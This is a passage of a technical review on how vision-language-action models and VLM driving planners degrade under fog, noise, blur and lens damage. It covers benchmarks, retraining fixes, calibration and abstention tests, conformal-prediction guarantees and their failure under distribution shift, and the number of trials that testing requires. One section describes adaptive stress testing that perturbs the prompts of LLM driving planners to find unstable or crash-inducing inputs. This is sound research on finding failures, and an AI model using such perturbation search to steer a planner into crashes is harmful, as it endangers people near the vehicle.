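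The same fog caused greater losses on the Long tasks than on the Spatial ones. At all three levels, the losses are roughly as expected if a Long task had three times as many chances to fail as a Spatial one. This fits the explanation that errors accumulate, though the two sets of tasks also differ in their objects and movements.

These results may not hold for another model. On a third set of tasks, level-5 fog left π0.5 with a 97% success rate but reduced that of VLA-Adapter, a much smaller model, to 0.2%. "Level 5" is a setting in a software library and has no common physical scale, so the results also don't show that fog is milder than blur in general. Guo and colleagues chose different strengths for π0 and found the reverse order for noise and blur, with 51% success under noise and 94% under motion blur.

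### Remedies, and the damage they were not built for

Guo and colleagues retrained π0 to give the same action for a corrupted input as for a clean one. In simplified form, their method looks for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(\omega(o)) - a \rVert^2$$

where $o$ is the clean input, $\omega$ a corruption, $\pi_\theta$ the model and $a$ the demonstrated action. Working through every corruption at every training step would be slow, so the software picks the one with the highest score

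$$r(\omega) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_\omega}}$$

Here $r(\omega)$ measures how much corruption $\omega$ has been raising the model's error, $n$ is the number of training steps so far, $n_\omega$ is the number of those steps that used $\omega$, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the software returns to rarely used corruptions. The method also trains the model against small worst-case errors in the actions.

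With extra training, the success rate rose from 21% to 94% with dead pixels and from 51% to 94% with random noise. The average over 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. Training on corruptions picked at random gave an average of only 61.8%, slightly worse than no extra training.

Guo and colleagues cite an outside force pushing the arm as a disturbance absent from training, and success under it rose only from 37% to 41%. A version they trained against action errors but not corrupted inputs is more telling. It averaged 62.0% success across six kinds of image damage, compared with 62.6% for the original π0. It did better than π0 with dead pixels but worse when the image was rotated or shifted.

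Fei and colleagues found a similar limit when they retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Success rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, which the new data included, but only from 22% to 30% with a different starting pose, which the data did not include.

Fu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing the model's structure. Their StableVLA adds a filter to VLA-Adapter, between the part that processes images and the language model. The filter weakens signals that vary independently of the rest, as random noise tends to. They trained it without any of the test corruptions. At level 5, average success rose from 59% to 82% on the Spatial tasks and from 26% to 45% on the Long ones. But under level-5 motion blur on the Long tasks, it still succeeded only 1% of the time, because blur removes detail that a filter can't restore.

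Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, placed a separate network in front of the VLA to repair each image. When black lines covered half the image, repair raised π0.5's success rate from 2% to 87%. Under random noise, however, it lowered the rate from 87% to 79%. Even on clean LIBERO images, repair lowered the success rate of SmolVLA, a smaller model, from 43% to 33%.

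The network was trained on the same kinds of damage and the same tasks as those in the test. This matters most for the black square that hid the centre of the image, where π0.5 recovered from 65% to 89%. The image contains no information about what is behind the square, so the network has to fill it in from patterns in its training data. If somebody has moved a cup, the network could draw a clean-looking one in the old place, with no obvious sign to the VLA or to an engineer reading the log that the cup had been filled in.

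Other methods intervene while the robot is working. BYOVLA, which Guo and colleagues used for comparison, finds distracting parts of the image to which the VLA is sensitive and paints over them. It also helped somewhat with dead pixels, a different kind of damage, raising π0's success rate from 21% to 43%, but its average gain across visual disturbances was only 4 percentage points. It needed about 50 times as much computing time as RobustVLA, roughly nine minutes per task compared with 11 seconds.

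Fang and colleagues adjust a driving network after each image, partly by checking its earlier plans against the car's later position. This method may be harder to apply to grasping, because an arm's joint sensors could show where the gripper went but not whether a cup was there. A robot that recognises it can't see could also ask a person for help.

### Trials on real robots

Fu and colleagues also tested three VLAs on a two-armed robot, the Astribot S1. They added noise and blur in software, but put real oil and a plastic cover on the lens. The table shows the models' success rates averaged over four tasks, with ten trials per task at each setting.

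| Model | Clean | Noise | Blur | Oil on the lens | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5 | 20.9 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5 | 7.6 | 23.3 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| StableVLA | 60.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 47.5 |

Fu and colleagues emphasise that StableVLA's success rate fell the least, and the model clearly improved on VLA-Adapter. But π0.5 started with a higher success rate and still succeeded more often in every condition except noise. For somebody choosing a robot, the remaining success rate matters more than the size of the drop.

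Simulation predicted these results poorly. In simulation, noise at levels 3 and 4 lowered π0.5's score on the Spatial tasks by no more than about 6 points. On the real robot, noise at levels 2 to 4 lowered it by 62 points and did far more harm than blur. The tasks and training data also differed, so the simulator is not the only possible cause of the gap, but a safety case clearly can't rely on a simulated margin alone.

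*LIBERO-VPro* reports a similar result from a second trial, on a Franka arm. When the scene camera's image was replaced with a black frame, π0.5 went from succeeding in all 20 trials to succeeding in one. In simulation, its success rate without that camera was 43%. When images were delayed by one planning cycle, π0.5 succeeded in only two of ten attempts to pick up and place an object, but in all ten attempts to move one across the table.

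RobustVLA also outperformed π0 on a real robot arm, succeeding in 95% of disturbed trials with 100 demonstrations of one task, compared with 65% for π0. Guo and colleagues again corrupted the images in software, and they left out external forces because these could have broken the robot.

Image damage added by software is easy to repeat, but it doesn't reproduce everything that happens to a real lens, where oil spreads, catches the light and stays until somebody cleans it. In both simulation and laboratory tests, success rates also don't distinguish between a robot that stops safely when it loses sight of a cup and one that carries on and spills hot coffee on someone, because both count as failures.

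## Does the model know when it cannot see, and can its uncertainty be guaranteed?

A robot that loses sight of a cup can stop in time only if some part of it detects the loss. The language model is one part that might, because it can describe an image and state its confidence in an answer. To find out how much this helps, researchers have to measure accuracy, calibration and abstention separately. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Abstention means declining to answer, which a model should do when the evidence is missing.

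Good calibration alone isn't enough. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

### Plausible answers without a picture

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 VLMs in 17 settings using DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions about driving scenes. One setting used clean images, and 15 used images degraded by problems such as fog, darkness, a splash on the lens or a failed camera. The last used a black image, so the model had only the text of the question.

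The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a road user is moving. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
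| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o did as well without an image as with one. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the image, which gives clues to the answer. For example, a vehicle in the middle of the front view is usually going ahead. Xie and colleagues attribute the results to such clues and to general knowledge from training. Most likely, the four models whose scores barely changed made little use of the image even when they had it, like the driving model that planned almost as well without its camera.

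The other three models lost between 20 and 37 points. A score far below 33% may be a good sign if the model declined to choose, because this kind of scoring counts a refusal as a mistake. The scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests the test had about 200 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Xie and colleagues examined whether the models could recognise the damage. When the question mentioned it, such as by asking about important objects on a snowy day, several models became more hesitant, and some replied that they couldn't answer from the image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points in fog and 13 in darkness. Without such a hint, the models rarely mentioned the damage. The hint weakens the evidence that the models noticed the damage, because the word "snowy" might make a model hesitate over a clear image too. A fairer test would also pair clear images with questions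 that mention snow.

In a more direct test, the models had to name the damage to the image. GPT-4o got 57% of the weather questions right, but only 29% of those about a splash or an obstruction on the lens. LLaVA-1.5 identified motion blur about 80% of the time, but recognising a bad image evidently did not change its answer, which remained "going ahead" whatever the damage.

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, held in 2025, that supports the same conclusion. Its driving track was based on DriveBench. In the final phase, the winning entry correctly answered every question about image damage but only 53% of the multiple-choice perception questions, while the organisers' baseline model scored 82% and 79% respectively. The entry won because it did much better on other questions, which raised its final score to 61.0, against the baseline's 43.5.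 The runner-up scored 99% on damage and 85% on perception, so an entry can do well on both. The contest scored answers for correctness and quality, and gave no marks for calibration or abstaining.

### Confidence that doesn't fall with accuracy

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* measures confidence directly, under simulated glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstruction. One of its measures is the expected calibration error. Software sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

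$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g \rvert$$

where $n_g$ of the $n$ answers are in group $g$. Zero is perfect.

Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 50%. The uncertainty score used here is separate from the model's stated confidence and depends partly on how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer.

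The table compares clean images with glare, on 1,117 questions about objects, counts and directions in nuScenes scenes. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
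| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

Qwen's accuracy fell by almost 13 points in glare, and its calibration error rose by 14. If the calibration error was all due to overconfidence, Qwen's average confidence hardly changed, at about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. Alpamayo R1's explanations also stayed the same in about two thirds of clips under heavy fog.

In glare, the AUROC of DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for questions about driving, dropped by almost 7 points, which means its uncertainty became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Its accuracy and calibration both improved slightly, so a test report with only those two measures would not show this decline.

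Fog did less harm than glare. With fog, Qwen's accuracy fell only to 40.6%, and its calibration error rose to 52.2%. On a separate set of questions from French driving theory tests, none of the four kinds of image damage changed any model's accuracy by more than about 2 percentage points. The models can probably answer many of those questions from knowledge of traffic rules, without much help from the picture.

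The figures for Alpamayo 1.5 are the most relevant to planners. It had the lowest calibration error on the nuScenes questions, but its AUROC was close to chance even on clean images. Both figures come from questions it answered in words, though, and the uncertainty in its trajectories might behave differently.

### Teaching a model to abstain

None of these measures shows whether a model will decline to answer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests this with pairs of inputs. The inputs in each pair share a question and a scene, but only one includes enough images to answer the question. If the question is whether a vehicle is moving, the other input might lack the earlier frames. The model passes a pair if it answers correctly with the full evidence and abstains without it.

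On 2,830 such pairs, five general-purpose VLMs answered between 30% and 71% of the questions for which they lacked the evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the motion questions correctly when it had enough images, which is all a conventional accuracy test would have measured. It passed only 1% of the motion pairs because it almost never abstained when the images were missing.

After fine-tuning on pairs from other scenes, the share of unsupported answers fell from 51% to 2% for Qwen3-VL and from 30% to 0.4% for Gemma-4-12B. Their accuracy with full evidence also rose, to 84% and 82% respectively, so the improvement did not come simply from declining to answer more often.

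It is unclear whether the training would help in fog. Nguyen and colleagues removed evidence by withholding whole frames or camera views, and every image that remained was sharp. A model could learn that one frame is not enough to answer a question about motion without learning anything about blurred or foggy frames. Researchers could apply the same method to fog by pairing a clear image with one so foggy that people can't answer the question from it.

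### What a planner's probabilities refer to

A planner can also assign probabilities to the manoeuvres it chooses between, but these may be unrelated to how well its sensors are working. *LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "uncertainty-aware" language-model planner that spreads probability over actions such as slowing down or changing lane. The probabilities reflect that more than one action can be reasonable, as at a junction without traffic lights, where a driver might either yield or go. In its main form, the planner, like DualAD, receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but no measure of how reliable they are, so a 60–40 split between yielding and going would look the same in fog as in sunshine.

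Such probabilities can still support a guarantee if engineers check them against cases where they know the right action. The usual method is conformal prediction, which turns a model's confidence into a set of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate.

### How conformal prediction works

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to language-model planning with a system called KnowNo. The robot acts alone when one action is clearly best and asks a person when several remain plausible. Suppose a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave". The procedure is as follows.

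1. Engineers collect $N$ calibration cases, each with a situation and an instruction.
2. For each case, the language model proposes four actions, labelled A to D, and software adds option E, "an option not listed here". Engineers mark the right one. The model's probability for each letter is its confidence $f$ in that action.
3. Software gives the case a score of $1 - f(\text{right action})$. The score is high when the model had little confidence in the right action.
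4. For a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least $1 - \hat q$. If exactly one is left, it carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of 0.2 or more. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, both stay in the set, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

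The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case is like the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places when software sorts all the scores together. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%, and whenever it is, the right action is in the set. (Ties can only raise the figure.)

More precisely, new cases are "like the old ones" if the new and old cases are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable.

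The argument doesn't assume that the language model is good. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets may be large. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The system still met its target, but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

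A sample of 99 cases can also be unrepresentative by chance. Over many such samples, coverage (the share of new cases in which the planner's set of actions contains the right one) averages 90%, but about one sample in a hundred would give less than 82%. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so they can be 99% confident of reaching the target coverage with their one sample.

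A task with several decisions needs another adjustment, because each action affects what the robot encounters next, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and score it by its worst step. If the right action passes the threshold at that step, the right actions at all the other steps pass too.

### What KnowNo achieved

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which the language model knew only in part. With a target success rate of 75%, the model chose the right plan in 76% of trials, and the robot completed the task in 74%. Without help, the robot completed the task in only 38% of trials. But the model asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

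In an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes the robot can carry it out, so a dropped bowl presumably lowers the completion rate but not the planning rate. It also assumes the person answers correctly when the robot asks.

The main limit for degraded sensing, which Ren and colleagues state themselves, is that the text given to the language model must describe the objects correctly. If a smear on the lens hides the plastic bowl and the text lists only the metal one, the model may assign nearly all its confidence to the metal bowl. That would leave one action in the set, and the robot would put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

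Later systems can extend the guarantee to mistakes in reading camera images. In *CPNav* (2026), a VLM scores possible moves for a robot searching a building for an object. Engineers calibrate the threshold for permitting a move on 500 complete search episodes. The scores from those episodes reflect any mistakes the VLM makes in reading the images, so the threshold allows for them. In new episodes exchangeable with those 500, the permitted moves are guaranteed to include the right route at the target rate. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes language models for robot planning, likewise calibrates on missions drawn independently from one distribution. Neither guarantee covers a robot with a fogged lens unless the calibration data included such robots.

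### How fog breaks the guarantee

Engineers might calibrate a planner in clear weather and find, as before, that the right action has a confidence of at least 0.2 in 90% of cases. In fog, that share could fall to 60%. Because the software still applies the old threshold, the set would then omit the right action in 40% of cases. The argument about ranks fails at its first step because scores in fog are not equally likely to fall in each of the 100 places.

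These omissions are more dangerous when fog shifts the model's confidence to one wrong action, because the set then contains only that action and the robot carries it out. If fog instead spreads the confidence across several actions, the set tends to grow or become empty, and the robot asks for help. The glare results suggest that confident errors are a real risk, since two of the five models kept an average confidence of over 90% while their accuracy fell.

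Engineers could restore exchangeability by collecting calibration cases in all weathers, in the same proportions as the car will meet them. The guarantee is then valid, but only as an average, which can hide fog just as an overall crash rate can. Suppose fog makes up 2% of driving, and the set contains the right action 92% of the time in clear weather and never in fog. The overall rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.92 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.90$$

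so the planner meets its 90% target although it is wrong every time in fog.

A planner's own behaviour can also break the assumption. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that changing safety margins can alter how the vehicles act, which changes the distribution of later scores. For example, if engineers make a car slow down whenever its prediction set contains several actions, more drivers will overtake it than in the calibration data.

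### Calibrating each condition separately

The most direct fix is to compute a separate threshold for each observation condition. The 90% guarantee then applies to fog separately, so good results in sunshine can't offset bad ones in fog. The car must also detect which condition it is in, which is a separate problem, and engineers need enough labelled cases from every condition.

*CompCPZ* (2026), a method for language-guided robot arms, takes this approach with families of actions instead of weather. It gives a number of cases that is sufficient for each family:

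$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\rho^2}\ln\frac{2}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the precision and $1 - \beta$ the confidence. For a precision of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, 738 cases are enough. Twenty combinations of weather, light and sensor failure would take about 15,000. Dense fog with one camera lost is rare enough that 738 examples could take years to collect on the road, and simulated examples need not be exchangeable with real ones.

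*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much separate thresholds can matter. A VLM checks the plans of SimLingo, the driving VLA mentioned earlier, in the CARLA simulator. The VLM receives the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it and judges whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision. The aim is to flag 90% of unsafe paths.

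Safe paths were far more common than unsafe ones, so a single threshold for both would mostly reflect the safe paths. Marques and colleagues therefore calibrate the two outcomes separately. They also give more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one. Each table cell gives the result for Qwen3-VL first and for NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 second.

| Method | Unsafe paths flagged | False alarms on safe paths |
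|---|---|---|
| VLM's own judgement | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Similar scenes weighted, one shared threshold | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, all scenes equal | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| Separate thresholds, similar scenes weighted | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

The full method comes close to 90% with both models, much better than the VLMs' own judgement, but it also raises an alarm on about half of the safe paths. With Qwen, there are roughly three false alarms for every true one, even in scenarios designed to provoke collisions. Collisions are much rarer on an ordinary drive, so nearly every alarm would be false.

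The near-90% result was also only observed in these scenes; the proof does not guarantee it. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that successive frames from one drive are correlated and that the test scenarios differ from the calibration ones, both of which break exchangeability. They did not test fog or noise. They also cite a mathematical result showing that, with finite data and no further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual scene. Engineers have to choose groups of scenes in advance, and the average coverage for a "fog" group can still hide poor coverage in the densest fog.

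### Reweighting the old cases

If engineers know how conditions in use will differ from those in the calibration data, they can reweight the old cases instead of collecting new ones. Each case with input $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

and the threshold comes from the weighted scores. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration cases are foggy, and fog will make up 40% of driving on a winter morning. Each foggy case then gets a weight of 20 and each clear one a weight of about 0.6. The 20 foggy cases carry 40% of the total weight, so a few unusual ones could move the threshold a long way. Without any foggy cases, the method can't work at all, because there is nothing to reweight. The result is also still an average.

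Reweighting also assumes that the correct action for a given input is the same in both settings. This is plausible for a planner that receives images, because the fog is visible in the image. It fails for a text planner such as DualAD, because the correct action when "60 meters ahead" is false in fog differs from the correct action when it is true in clear weather, and no weights on the text can correct that.

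### Allowing for a bounded shift

The remaining approach accepts that conditions will change and limits how much harm this can do. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the scores in calibration and in use, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Then

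$$\text{coverage in use} \ge 1 - \epsilon - d$$

A planner with 90% coverage in clear weather still has at least 60% in fog if $d$ is 0.3. If $d$ is 0.9 or more, the bound guarantees no coverage.

*C-GRPO* (2026) uses the same distance to bound coverage for a language model that answers questions in text. After calibration on school mathematics, coverage stayed well above the bound even on much harder science questions. That is encouraging, since the bound describes the worst case, but a change of subject may affect a model's scores quite differently from a change in the weather.

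Engineers can also allow for the shift in advance by setting a stricter threshold. To keep 90% coverage when $d$ may be as large as 0.06, they calibrate for 96%, which makes the sets larger, so the robot asks more often. With a 10% error target, this works only for small shifts, because once $d$ reaches 0.1 they would have to calibrate for 100%, which means keeping every action and asking every time.

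Other versions measure the shift differently but also require someone to choose a limit on it before the system encounters fog. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a guarantee that holds for any distribution within a chosen radius of the training distribution. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes larger prediction sets based on an assumed limit on the divergence. The sound way to choose either limit is to measure scores in fog, and an engineer who has those scores could use them to calibrate for fog directly.

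### The size of the error target

Even a valid 90% guarantee is far below what driving requires. It suits a robot that can wait while a person picks the right bowl. But a car moving at 20 metres a second can't wait for an answer, so an uncertain set would have to trigger a cautious manoeuvre.

A lower target error rate $\epsilon$ requires more calibration data. The rule gives a usable threshold only with at least $1/\epsilon - 1$ calibration cases, which is 9 for a 10% error rate, 999 for 0.1%, and about a million for one error in a million. Ren and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step cases. At that rate, labeling a million would take nearly 4,000 hours, and calibrating each condition separately would multiply that by the number of conditions. Even at one error in a million, a planner that makes one decision a second would omit the right action about once in 278 hours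 of driving, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one safety-critical perception mistake in a billion hours.

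## Can testing or mathematical proof cover the range of observation conditions?

Engineers can also set the planner's own confidence aside and count how often it fails. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of independent trials, the chance that $n$ trials all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need a run of passes so long that a planner with a rate of $p$ would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

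$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that failure is rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If testers decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need about 4,740. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is a lenient standard for a car. If each trial is 20 seconds of driving in fog, that rate means a failure about every five and a half hours.

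By the same formula, a short run of good results proves little. *Alpha* (2026) compares a language-model planner for a robot arm with a scripted one. In all 60 matched pairs of runs, most of them with physical faults, the planners either both succeeded or both failed. The paper concludes that the language model has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under such disturbances. But 60 pairs without a disagreement are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 4.9%. The pairs cover five conditions, an average of 12 each, and with only 12 pairs the limit rises to about 22%. Agreement also doesn't show that either planner is safe, since both failed in 27 of the 60 pairs.

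### From 50 conditions to 1,125

Suppose testers want the same assurance for ten kinds of image corruption at five severities each. That makes 50 conditions, each needing its own 2,995 trials. Two corruptions can also occur together, such as fog and a dirty lens. The 45 possible pairs, with 25 combinations of severity each, add 1,125 conditions.

| What the tests cover | Cells | Failure-free trials | Time on one computer, at 20 seconds a trial |
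|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption at one severity | 1 | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| Ten corruptions, five severities | 50 | 149,750 | 35 days |
| All pairs of corruptions | 1,125 | 3,369,375 | 2.1 years |
| All groups of three | 15,000 | 44,925,000 | 28 years |

Fei and colleagues found that two changes together hurt a robot's performance more than their separate effects would predict, so testers can't infer the results for pairs of corruptions from tests of single ones. A few hundred computers can run 3.4 million simulated trials, but running that many on a road or a real robot is impractical. The simulated trials would also cover only one fixed set of traffic scenes, light levels and prompts.

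A planner with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in every cell, ten times better than the target, would probably not pass, because it would fail at least once in about 13 of the 50 cells. Testers would then have to run more trials in those cells, under rules set beforehand so that they couldn't repeat each test until it passed.

The trials must also be independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that successive decisions in a moving car are often linked, so this assumption is approximate at best. A planner that passes 2,995 consecutive frames of one drive through fog has passed something closer to one trial. They also show that if a log records that a safety monitor was wrong, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce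 dangerously optimistic claims.

### What makes the burden smaller

Testers can save trials by assuming that the failure rate changes smoothly with severity. If it differs by at most 0.0005 between neighbouring levels, they can skip levels 1, 3 and 5 by showing that the rate is below 0.0005 at levels 2 and 4. This takes 5,990 trials at each of those two levels, or 11,980 in total, only 20% fewer than the 14,975 needed to test all five. The assumption can also be badly wrong. On one set of tasks, for instance, random noise did little harm to π0.5's success rate until the highest level, where the rate collapsed.

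Testers could cut the number of trials much further, to 2,995 per corruption, by assuming that the most severe level is the most dangerous. But that assumption may be wrong, because He and colleagues found that a driving model collided more often when given a very blurred image than when given no image. A planner might also stop in dense fog but drive on in moderate fog, which would make moderate fog more dangerous.

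With importance sampling, testers test rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then correct for the difference. They weight each result by how often its condition occurs on the road divided by how often it occurs in the tests, the same kind of weight used in reweighting calibration cases. Suppose dense fog with a stationary car ahead occurs on one trip in 10,000. Testers would need about three million randomly sampled trips to show that it causes fewer than one failure per million trips. If they stage the condition deliberately, 299 failure-free trials are enough to show that it causes a failure less than 1% of the time, and 1% of one in 10,000 is one in a million. This calculation requires knowing how often the condition occurs. If it really occurs on one trip in 1,000, the trials only show that it causes fewer than one failure per 100,000 trips, a limit ten times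 higher than claimed. The 299 trials also provide no evidence about dangerous conditions that nobody thought to stage.

Simulation makes each trial easier to run but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, point out that a simulator has to represent the real world accurately for its results to be valid, though they cite work in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. A crude simulator can reveal a fault but still be useless for estimating how often the fault occurs. For VLAs, the evidence that simulation results apply to real robots is weak so far. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a robustness study of three VLAs, leaves open whether its findings carry over from simulation to real robots, and robot trials by Fu and colleagues showed that simulation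 had greatly underestimated the harm from noise.

### When an update voids the evidence

Strictly, a trial is evidence only about the software version tested. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a set of records applies to version 5.2 driving in a city on a dry day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres a second. An update to version 5.3 would therefore start with no records. They cite statistical methods that carry over older evidence by assuming that the update is an improvement. For a neural planner, that assumption needs its own evidence, since further training on local roads made the driving network LTF drift out of its lane.

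Testers can instead measure how often the two versions behave differently. For the same set of scenes,

$$P(\text{new version fails}) \le P(\text{old version fails}) + P(\text{versions differ})$$

Showing that the versions differ in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenes takes another 2,995 comparisons without a difference, so this saves no trials. The trials are easier, though, because testers can replay recorded images and don't have to judge whether each plan was safe. Deciding what counts as a difference is hard, because almost any change to a VLA will move its trajectories by a few centimetres. If testers ignore movements this small, they have to show that the movements are harmless.

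Changes outside the model can also invalidate the evidence. In Huang and colleagues' test van, running display software more than doubled Alpamayo 1.5's response time. A sensible rule is that any change to the parameters, prompt, numerical precision, computer or other software on that computer voids the evidence, unless someone shows that the change affects neither the plans nor their timing.

### Searching for failures

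Random trials find rare failures slowly. Adaptive stress testing uses earlier results to steer each new trial towards conditions in which the system does badly. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models that drive a car in a simple highway simulator. The models read a text description of the traffic and choose one of five actions: merge left, merge right, accelerate, slow down or do nothing.

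The software freezes the simulator at one moment and then changes the prompt step by step. Of the nine possible changes, two set the driving instructions to cautious or aggressive, and four withhold one kind of data each (position, speed, acceleration or lane), as if a sensor had failed. The other three remove the worked examples, add noise to the numbers and shuffle the order of the details. Since at least one kind of data must remain, there are 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible settings for each frozen scene.

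At every new setting the model answers five times, and the software scores how much the answers disagree:

$$H = -\eta \sum_{a} \frac{C_a}{5}\ln\frac{C_a}{5}$$

where $C_a$ is the number of times the model chose action $a$, and $\eta$ scales the score to run from 0, when all five answers agree, to 1, when all five differ. The settings form a tree in which each branch adds one change. A Monte Carlo tree search explores it, returning to branches that have raised the score while still trying some that it has neglected. An alternative score uses the simulator's own reward, and so looks for actions that lead to a crash.

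The team searched 20 scenes for each of three small open models. A full search tried nearly all 240 settings, and two smaller versions tried about 60. The table gives the percentage of tried settings in which the five answers included at least three different actions.

| Model | Full search | Cheap search, long branches | Cheap search, short branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 61 | 64 | 61 |
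| Dolphin 3.0, 8 billion | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 24 | 18 | 27 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the cheap searches describe a model about as well as the full one. That seems right, but it also suggests that the searches did not home in on trouble. Sixty settings picked at random would have given about the same percentages as the full search. (The software was maximising the disagreement score, which is finer than this count, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.)

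Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of danger. If a car has lost its speed readings, it may be reasonable for a model's answers to vary between slowing down and changing lane, whereas a model that chooses to accelerate into a truck five times out of five scores zero for disagreement. Searching by reward avoids this problem. In ten closed-loop drives with Qwen, prompts that this kind of search had marked as bad could cause crashes. Chakraborty and colleagues say it was hard to cause them consistently because the new scenes differed from the 20 they had searched. When they used the full searches to predict which new situations would lead a model to give three or more different answers, the AUROC was 85% for Qwen but only 63% for Llama and 56% for Dolphin. They leave VLAs, and therefore camera images, to future work.

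Hodge and colleagues search for dangerous layouts of obstacles instead of dangerous prompts. They use one language model to propose scenes from a robot's safety requirements and a second to critique them, and they use simulation results to guide the next proposals. They report that this finds more edge cases than the baseline methods.

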